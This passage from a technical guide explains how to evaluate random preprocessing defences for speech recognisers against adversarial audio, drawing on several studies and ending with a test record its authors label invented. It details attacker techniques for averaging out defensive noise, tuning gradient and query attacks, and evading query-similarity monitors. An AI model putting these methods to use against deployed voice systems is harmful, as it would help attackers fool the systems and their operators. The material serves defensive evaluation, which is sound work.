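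White-box attackers, by contrast, could get useful gradients by ignoring variable-bit-rate compression, because it changes the waveform so little. In a test with Carlini and Wagner's L₂ attack, this reduced accuracy from 89.7% to 19.6% for AAC and from 87.4% to 27.6% for MP3, and made the perturbations at most 4.1 dB louder. With constant-bit-rate AAC, the same attack needed perturbations about 20 dB louder than it did without accounting for the compression.

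The variable-bit-rate versions therefore left the system vulnerable but made it hard for an attacker to use its scores to guide a search. Repeating a query doesn't help, because the same file always gets the same score. An attacker can instead add a little random noise to each copy before submitting it and average the results, which smooths out the jumps in the score. A larger search step may have a similar effect. A defender should test variable-bit-rate compression against both methods before relying on it.

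### Averaging against adversarially trained models

Chen and colleagues also combined the transformations with adversarial training on AudioNet, a speaker recogniser for 251 people. They increased FAKEBOB's queries per gradient estimate from 50 to 300. The table shows the share of recordings for which the system named the right speaker. PGD, the white-box attack described earlier, ran for 100 steps and used EOT where the defence was random.

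| Training and preprocessing | Clean | PGD | FAKEBOB | SirenAttack | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| Adversarial training | 95.7% | 53.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 0.03% |
| with audio turbulence | 95.6% | 59.2% | 94.7% | 95.4% | 39.8% |
| with FeCo | 97.8% | 85.5% | 98.1% | 97.4% | 39.9% |

Adding turbulence or FeCo improved accuracy against both FAKEBOB and SirenAttack. Adding any of four fixed transformations (quantisation, median smoothing, average smoothing or down-sampling) lowered accuracy against FAKEBOB below that of adversarial training alone. This is better evidence that randomness matters than the earlier comparison with AMR compression, although it still tests only FAKEBOB's ordinary search method.

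The experiment's description says the attacks used EOT with 50 draws, but it lists the white-box and black-box attacks together, so it's unclear whether FAKEBOB averaged its queries. If it did, each update would have taken 15,000 queries, and under the linear model, making those queries in different directions would probably have given a better estimate. The published code doesn't settle the question, because it lets users add EOT to different attacks but its FAKEBOB example attacks a fixed transformation without EOT.

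With the FeCo defence, accuracy under the FAKEBOB attack was 98.1%, slightly above the 97.8% on clean recordings, so the attack apparently had no effect. A defender who gets such a result should check how the loss changed during the search, because a flat curve would suggest that the attack needed different settings.

The PGD results changed considerably when Chen and colleagues tuned the attack by increasing the number of draws from 1 to 300, using 1,000 of the test recordings. Accuracy with turbulence stopped falling at about 50 draws, while accuracy with FeCo kept falling until about 275. They use the number of draws at which accuracy stops falling as a measure of how much randomness a transformation adds, and conclude that FeCo adds more than turbulence.

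With 275 draws and smaller steps, accuracy with FeCo fell to 60.6%, compared with 85.5% in the table. A tuned attack reduced accuracy with adversarial training alone to 47.0%, so FeCo's advantage shrank from about 32 percentage points to 14. The 85.5% came from an adaptive attack with 50 draws, which many readers would have considered thorough. Files on the SpeakerGuard project page also use 50 draws in a one-step gradient attack on FeCo. A defender should keep raising M until the result stops changing, and should also tune the step size.

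The tuned attack evaluated the FeCo model 27,500 times per recording, compared with 100 times for the model with adversarial training alone. It used gradients, which a query attack doesn't have, so the ratio of 275 isn't a reliable estimate of how many times more queries a query attack would need.

On images, Qin and colleagues combined adversarial training with noise at ν = 0.05 and tuned the search step and the number of readings for each attack. The noise raised the Square attack's failure rate from 49.9% to 73.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 15.9% to 38.6% on ImageNet, while clean accuracy fell by about 2 and 3.5 percentage points respectively. These gains are more convincing than those against FAKEBOB because the attacks could average out the noise, though over at most ten readings.

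### Searching for a high probability of success

An attacker can measure how often a recording succeeds and try to raise that rate, instead of averaging scores. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea for an attacker who sees only the predicted label. The attacker looks for a centre x′ and a noise distribution such that recordings drawn around x′ fool the system with at least a chosen probability p.

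The attack has three phases:

1. Find a centre around which enough noisy copies fool the system. The attacker can start from a perturbation made with another model's features, or from a random centre that already works and a binary search that reduces the perturbation.
2. Move the centre closer to the decision boundary to make the perturbation smaller, while keeping the probability of success above p.
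3. Draw finished adversarial examples from the distribution. These need no further queries, although the attacker can still test them.

To estimate the probability that a noisy copy succeeds, the attacker submits many copies, counts the successes and calculates a lower confidence limit. If all 100 copies succeed, the true probability is at least 97% with 95% confidence. If 95 succeed, it is at least about 90%. The defender preprocesses every submission, so the estimate already includes the defence's randomness.

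This makes the attack well suited to use against random preprocessing. Most of the attacks discussed so far treat a changed answer as an error, but here the attacker measures it as part of the estimate. A recording that succeeds once by luck would have little effect on that estimate.

The guarantee applies to a file newly drawn from the attacker's distribution, and a particular file may do better or worse. If the distribution has a 90% success rate, every file might succeed on 90% of submissions, or 90% of the files might always succeed and the rest always fail. An attacker who plans to use a single file would still need to test that file repeatedly.

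For Gaussian noise, the argument behind the defender's certificate also limits how far the attacker can move the centre without new queries. If the success rate is at least 97% and the attacker wants to keep it above 90%, the centre can move by 0.6 times the noise's standard deviation in L₂ norm. With a standard deviation of 0.01, that is 0.006, while the noise in a five-second clip has a norm of about 2.83. Larger moves would need new measurements, so the attacker still needs queries to search, even with the guarantee.

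Hong and colleagues tested the attack on three image datasets and LibriSpeech, and report that it broke random preprocessing, adversarial training and systems that detect suspicious queries. This is the most direct challenge to random preprocessing from a black-box attack tested on speech. They describe the LibriSpeech work as speech recognition, but define the attack for a classifier with a fixed set of labels. Against a system that outputs whole transcripts, the attacker would have to define success, for example as an exact sentence or a word error rate above some limit.

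A defender who tests this attack should also measure the loudness of the finished audio, including the attacker's noise, which remains in it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would be 20 dB below speech with an average amplitude of 0.1, and many listeners could probably hear it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the first phase often produces large perturbations, and they use the second phase to shrink them. They also report that a diffusion model can remove more of the noise while keeping the guarantee.

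### Voting does the averaging for the attacker

Combining several noisy copies of each recording also gives attackers more consistent feedback, as with ROVER. Qin and colleagues say that majority voting helps the attacker estimate gradients and increases the computation needed to run the model.

If the system returns a score averaged over 16 noisy copies, the standard deviation of that score is a quarter of what it would be with one copy. At α = 20, the one-sided factor falls from 801 to 51, as if the attacker had averaged 16 readings of each score but used only one query. The defender has to run all 16 transcriptions. To restore the original factor, the defender would have to make the noise four times as strong, which would lose much of the accuracy gained by combining the copies.

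Voting on the final text has mixed effects. Suppose the system uses 15 copies and returns the attacker's sentence only if most of them produce it. The table shows how often a submission would succeed.

| Success with one copy | Success with a vote over 15 copies |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 21% |
| 60% | 79% |
| 80% | 99.6% |

The vote nearly eliminates lucky successes, so replaying an unreliable recording is much less useful. But it also makes the change from failure to success much sharper, so an attacker needs far fewer queries to tell a recording that works on 40% of copies from one that works on 60%. ROVER votes word by word, so it wouldn't follow these figures exactly.

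A mathematical certificate holds even if voting helps the attacker search, but only within its radius, which was tiny in the earlier example. Outside that radius, the defender has to weigh the accuracy gained by voting against the easier search it gives the attacker.

If the noise would make transcripts too inaccurate without a vote, the operator can return only the final text, not the averaged scores. Evaluators should then run the query attack against the complete system, including the vote, because testing it on one noisy copy would overestimate how much the noise slows the attacker.

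### Detecting repeated queries

Averaging works only if the system draws new random noise each time the attacker submits the same recording. The system could prevent this by calculating the noise from the audio file and a secret key, so that identical files always get the same noise. But the attacker could get completely new noise by inaudibly changing the last bit of one sample. Ignoring such tiny differences when choosing the noise would make the system harder to fool, but the attacker could still make slightly larger changes.

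The defender can also store past queries and look for new ones that closely resemble them. Recordings of live speech almost never match sample by sample, even when the same person repeats a sentence, but a query attack may submit thousands of versions of one recording. If μ = 0.001 and the speech has an average amplitude of 0.1, neighbouring queries differ by only about 1% of that amplitude.

According to Hong and colleagues, Blacklight, which compares queries in this way, can detect most existing black-box attacks every time. Their attack evades it by adding enough noise to make the queries less similar. Blacklight's original results therefore don't show how well a query memory would work against an attacker who knows about it.

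Random preprocessing and query monitoring can partly reinforce each other. The noise makes the attacker send more queries, which gives the monitor more chances to detect the attack. Exact repeats are especially easy to detect, so the monitor may force the attacker to use new directions. Under the linear model, though, new directions are at least as efficient as repeats for estimating gradients, and a larger search step could weaken both defences by making the noise less effective and the queries less alike.

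Qin and colleagues point out that if an attacker leaves long gaps between queries, the operator has to keep a long history and compare each new recording with all of it, which they think would take a lot of resources. Comparing short fingerprints of the audio would take fewer resources, but the fingerprints would have to match even when the recordings differ by more than a few samples. The operator would also need to compare queries across accounts, since an attacker could split the search among several.

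Legitimate users may also submit repeated audio. An app may resend a file after a network error, and many devices may record the same advertisement or station announcement. Blocking every account that submits similar audio would block these users too. Returning the earlier transcript for a close match avoids this and gives the attacker no new random draw, but it could return the wrong text when a small difference between the recordings matters, or repeat an earlier mistake.

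To test a monitor, the defender should run the attack with repeats, with new directions and with larger search steps, and record how many queries each version makes before the monitor reacts. The defender should also run the monitor with the same settings on innocent traffic to count false alarms. Even a perfect monitor can't detect a transfer attack, because the attacker may need to submit only the finished recording.

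## Measuring and reporting the result

The same adversarial recording can fail against a randomly defended system on one submission and succeed on the next. Evaluators therefore have to define success before testing, because the definition can change the result as much as the noise level does.

### Three ways to count a success

The evaluator replays each finished recording several times, with a fresh random draw each time, and can then calculate three figures:

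- Success per replay is the share of submissions that work. It suits an attacker who gets one chance, or a broadcast that reaches many devices, each with its own random draw.
- Success on most replays counts a recording only if it works more than half the time. It suits an attacker who needs reliable audio.
- Success within k attempts is the chance that at least one of k submissions works. For a recording that works with probability p, it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. It suits an attacker who can keep trying.

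The table compares two invented sets of ten recordings. In set A, every recording works on 10% of draws. In set B, one recording always works and the other nine never do.

| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Success per replay | 10% | 10% |
| Success on most replays | 0% | 10% |
| Success within 10 attempts | 65% | 10% |

The evaluator should calculate the probability of success within k attempts for each recording, then average the results. Putting the average rate of 10% into the formula would give 65% for both sets, which is wrong for set B.

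Studies of image classifiers often judge success by combining outputs from many random draws. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues took a majority vote over 500 predictions in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022). *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair evaluation should average the classifier's output over enough draws to estimate the mean accurately, and notes that evaluations typically used about 10 to 30 draws.

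These rules suit a system that votes or averages, but not a speech recogniser that transcribes each submission once. A recording that works on 30% of draws fails a majority vote, but if an attacker submits it ten times to a recogniser that transcribes once, it has a 97% chance of working at least once.

### How many replays are enough

If a recording works on all 20 replays, its true success rate could still be below 100%. At a true rate of p, the probability of 20 successes is p²⁰, which is below 5% when p is less than about 86%. The 95% lower bound is therefore about 86%. By the same reasoning, no successes in 20 replays gives an upper bound of about 14%.

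A recording that never worked in the test could still work on one submission in seven, and at that rate an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one success in five attempts. Even at a 5% success rate, 14 attempts would give the attacker a better than even chance. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the evaluator needs 299 replays without a success.

Twenty replays are also too few to classify recordings that work about half the time. A recording with a true success rate of 40% has a 13% chance of working on at least 11 of 20 replays, but it would almost never work on more than half of 500 replays.

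Extra replays don't make up for a small number of recordings. A test with 100 recordings and 20 replays of each has 2,000 submissions, but the submissions of one recording tend to give similar results. The evaluator can allow for this with a bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 recordings at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keep all the replays of each one.
2. Calculate the success rate for this new set.
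3. Repeat both steps several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

### Attackers who keep trying

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who repeatedly submits the same input. It calls the advantage gained this way the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in.

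If a randomized classifier labels an input correctly with probability p, it labels all N submissions of that input correctly with probability pᴺ, which shrinks as N grows. A classifier that reuses the same noise always gives the same answer, so resubmitting the input doesn't help the attacker. Fixed noise is therefore safer on average, but not for every input, because an input that fools the classifier once will always fool it.

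Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images with a classifier that votes over several noisy copies. The attacker kept submitting ordinary test images until the classifier made a mistake. As the number of attempts rose, the random version became less accurate than the frozen one, even with 100 copies per vote. This is another reason to include unaltered recordings in the test, as recommended earlier.

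Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible, but their argument is mainly about attackers who know the model's weights, and they acknowledge earlier evidence that randomness helps against black-box query attacks. Freezing the noise would remove that benefit. Fresh noise makes the attacker's search harder but gives a finished attack recording more chances to work, so an evaluation should measure both effects.

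### Why random defences are hard to evaluate

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes defences with random elements as "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and concludes that adding randomness without a principled reason rarely helps. Part of the difficulty, according to Lucas and colleagues, is that randomness also weakens the black-box attacks evaluators often use to check whether a defence is merely giving gradient attacks misleading gradients. A weak defence can therefore pass both the gradient and black-box tests.

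Gao and colleagues revisited five image defences that earlier researchers had broken with EOT, the averaging attack described above. They switched off the averaging and tuned the number of updates and the step size instead. The attacks still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images, with no more gradient calculations than before. For one defence, the number of calculations fell from 30,000 to 200.

Averaging helped against stronger noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on images scaled from 0 to 1. Given 1,000 gradient calculations, an attack that made 100 updates, each averaged over ten draws, succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for one that made 1,000 updates from single draws. An evaluator should therefore tune the ordinary attack first, then add averaging while keeping the total number of calculations the same.

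### Four controls

The first control is the undefended model. The evaluator runs the same attack on it, with the same number of queries but with settings tuned for that model, to confirm that the attack works without the defence.

To measure how much the randomness contributes, the evaluator also tests the same transformation with fixed noise. This means resetting the random seed to the same value before every query, and repeating the test with several seeds in case one is unusual. If the attack succeeds on 10% of recordings with fresh noise and 90% with fixed noise, the randomness provides most of the protection. If it succeeds on 10% with both, the protection comes from something else, such as denoising or retraining.

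Lucas and colleagues used this control on DiffPure, a diffusion purifier for images. Under a gradient attack, accuracy was 67% with one frozen noise pattern, 83% when the system alternated between two patterns and 88% with fresh noise. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising. The 21 percentage points gained by switching from frozen to fresh noise could be real protection, or the attack could have been poorly suited to changing noise.

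The third is ordinary noise of equal size, which the evaluator adds to clean recordings in place of the attacker's perturbation. In the Whisper comparison described earlier, Prescott and colleagues used the same limit on sample amplitude for the noise and the attack. But a perturbation that pushes every sample to that limit is 4.8 dB louder than uniform noise within it, so matching their power is better.

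The fourth is a white-box attack with EOT, using the same perturbation limit. It tests whether adversarial audio exists, which is useful to know even if real attackers will never have the weights. If this attack succeeds and the query attack fails, the defence only makes the audio hard to find. If both fail, the defence may be strong or the white-box attack may be weak, so the evaluator should check whether the white-box attack's loss improved as it ran.

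Freezing the randomness also allows a brute-force check. Lucas and colleagues pick between one and six directions in the input space and test a grid of combinations within the allowed distance. They tried this on an image defence already known to mislead gradient attacks. Of the vulnerable images found by all the methods together, the grid found 95% and a single run of the gradient attack found 63%. The number of combinations rises quickly with the number of directions, and nine steps along each of six directions give up to 531,441. For speech, the method seems more suitable for untargeted attacks, because a small grid is unlikely to contain an input that the system transcribes as one chosen sentence.

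### Count every query and vary the budget

The query count should include everything the attacker sends to the system:

- repeated readings of the same recording
- checks on an apparent success
- restarts and failed runs
- queries that the attacker uses to tune the attack on the target

The evaluator's replays after the attack don't count toward the attacker's query total, but if the report gives success within ten attempts, those attempts do. For white-box attacks, the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* multiplies the number of updates by the number of draws per update and compares the result to a query budget.

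In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), Gao and colleagues say that random preprocessing hinders black-box attackers who make few queries, but they found no evidence that it works against white-box attackers. The query budget therefore matters, because a test that stops at 10,000 queries can't show whether the attack would have succeeded at 100,000.

The evaluator can plot the whole curve from one set of runs by saving the attack's best recording so far after, for example, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 queries, then replaying each one later. This also avoids the stopping error described earlier, because the final figures don't depend on one lucky answer during the search.

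The horizontal distance between the defended and undefended curves shows how many more queries the attack needs to reach the same success rate against the defence. If the attack reaches 50% success after 2,000 queries without the defence and 30,000 with it, the defence increases the number of queries needed for that success rate by a factor of 15. If the defended curve levels off well below the undefended one, the attack has either stalled or reached a real limit, and the white-box control can help determine which.

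The average number of queries per successful attack is a poor substitute for the curve. If a defence stops all the difficult attacks, only the easy ones remain in the average, which can then fall even though the defence is working.

### Report clean accuracy beside the attack results

Every attack result needs an accompanying word error rate on clean audio, from the same version of the system and measured as described in the section on choosing the noise level. This matters particularly after retraining.

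Gao and colleagues tested BaRT, which applies several random transformations to an image, with up to six at once. Training the classifier on transformed images brought clean accuracy back above 90%, but the white-box attack then succeeded almost every time. They argue that a model trained to ignore the random changes also loses the protection those changes gave it. A report that combines clean accuracy after retraining with attack results from before it would mix results from two different models.

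Leaving out inputs that the system already gets wrong can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues illustrate their argument with a classifier that sorts single numbers into two groups, centred on −1 and +1. The attacker can move each number by up to 1, and the defence adds a random value with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The first two columns follow from their formulas, and the third column is the product of the first two.

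| Version | Correct without attack | Share of those still correct under attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random value added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Classifier adjusted to the added value | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Adjusted, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The system classifies exactly half of all inputs correctly under attack, with or without the defence. The defence seems to raise robustness from 59.4% to 70.4% when the test counts only inputs classified correctly before the attack. This increase comes entirely from the defended system making more mistakes on clean inputs, which are then excluded from the test. A speech test should therefore include every recording, or use the same fixed set for every version of the system.

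### How the attack changed the result for neural codecs

Prescott and colleagues (2026) show how much a defence's apparent strength can depend on the attack. They tested neural audio codecs, which are networks that compress a recording and then rebuild it using a series of codebooks, or lists of stored patterns. The first codebook supplies the closest match to the sound's internal representation, and each later one supplies the closest match to what the earlier ones left over. Using more codebooks preserves more detail, which may include more of the attacker's perturbation.

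Prescott and colleagues placed three codecs (EnCodec, DAC and Mimi) in front of the base versions of Whisper and Wav2Vec 2.0, and varied the depth from 2 to 32 codebooks. All the attacks were white-box and untargeted, ran for 100 updates and used English audiobook recordings. They differed in how they calculated the gradient:

- PGD ignored the codec and attacked the recogniser alone.
- BPDA+EOT ran the audio through the codec, but calculated the gradient as if the codec had left it unchanged. It averaged over eight copies of the input with slight noise.
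- SoftVQ-PGD replaced each choice of a single pattern with a weighted mixture of patterns during the attack, so that it could calculate a gradient through the codebooks. The final test used the real codec.

The table shows Whisper's word error rate. The tests used 1,000 recordings for PGD and 500 of those for BPDA+EOT. The first row has no preprocessing, so there is no codec to account for and all its results come from plain PGD.

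| Preprocessing | PGD, limit 0.001 | BPDA+EOT, limit 0.005 | BPDA+EOT, limit 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain PGD) | 38.5% | 76.8% | 95.5% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% | 107.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% | 55.1% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.5% | 7.1% | 24.7% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.1% | 7.0% | 16.1% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.9% | 7.0% | 23.2% |

Under PGD, the neural codecs beat MP3 and Opus, and a medium depth often worked best. The neural codecs looked even stronger under BPDA+EOT, which caused fewer errors than PGD even though it accounted for the codec and could change each sample by five times as much. An attacker with more knowledge and a looser limit could always use PGD instead, so this result suggests that BPDA+EOT was working badly.

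The attack's loss also indicated this problem, since it barely improved under BPDA+EOT but improved much more under SoftVQ-PGD. At a limit of 0.005, SoftVQ-PGD caused far more errors at shallow and medium depths, and the advantage of a medium depth largely disappeared. An operator who chose the depth from the PGD results would have relied on a weakness of the attack.

SoftVQ-PGD isn't a worst case either, because Prescott and colleagues used one fixed schedule for its mixtures and didn't tune it for each codec. They also tested codec depth, not randomness. The codecs had no random draws for the attacker to average out, and the noise in BPDA+EOT came from the attack itself. The lesson for random defences is to try several attacks and compare their loss curves before trusting a low error rate.

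### A test record

The defence and all the figures in the record below are invented. The query attacks had access to more information than most commercial services return, which makes the test stricter.

| Set-up | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| System | English recogniser for voice commands |
| Defence | Gaussian noise, ν = 0.008, fresh for every query; one transcription per query; recogniser trained on noise |
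| Attacker sees | Text and character probabilities for every frame |
| Attacker knows | Type and level of noise, but not the weights |
| Goal | One chosen three-word sentence, matched exactly |
| Limit | No sample changes by more than 0.01 |
| Recordings | 100, with one target each |
| Query attacks | Paired gradient estimation; particle swarm that re-scores its best candidate |
| Settings tried | Search steps from 0.001 to 0.03; 1, 4 or 16 readings per score; three update sizes; tuned on 20 other recordings |
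| Replays | 20 per saved recording, separate from the search |

The next table gives the results of the stronger query attack at each budget. The budget includes repeated readings, checks and restarts.

| Queries per recording | Undefended | Frozen noise, average of 5 patterns | Fresh noise, most replays | Fresh noise, per replay | Fresh noise, within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12% | 11% | 0% | 0.4% | 3% |
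| 10,000 | 68% | 66% | 6% | 8% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 91% | 90% | 41% | 39% | 58% |

| Other results | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| 95% interval for the 41% | 31% to 51% |
| Clean word error rate, all users | 5.0% for the original model, 5.4% with the defence |
| Clean word error rate, quiet speakers | 6.1% for the original model, 6.6% with the defence |
| Accuracy limit, set before the test | A rise of no more than 0.5 percentage points in any group |
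| Ordinary noise as loud as the attack | Target sentence in 0 of 2,000 submissions; word error rate 5.6% |
| White-box attack with EOT | 97 of 100 recordings work on most replays; no further change above 200 draws |
| Not tested | Transcript-only attacks, transfer attacks, playback through a loudspeaker |
| Conclusion | Fresh noise greatly slows these query attacks, but adversarial audio still exists for nearly every recording. An attacker with 100,000 queries and ten attempts succeeds more often than not. |
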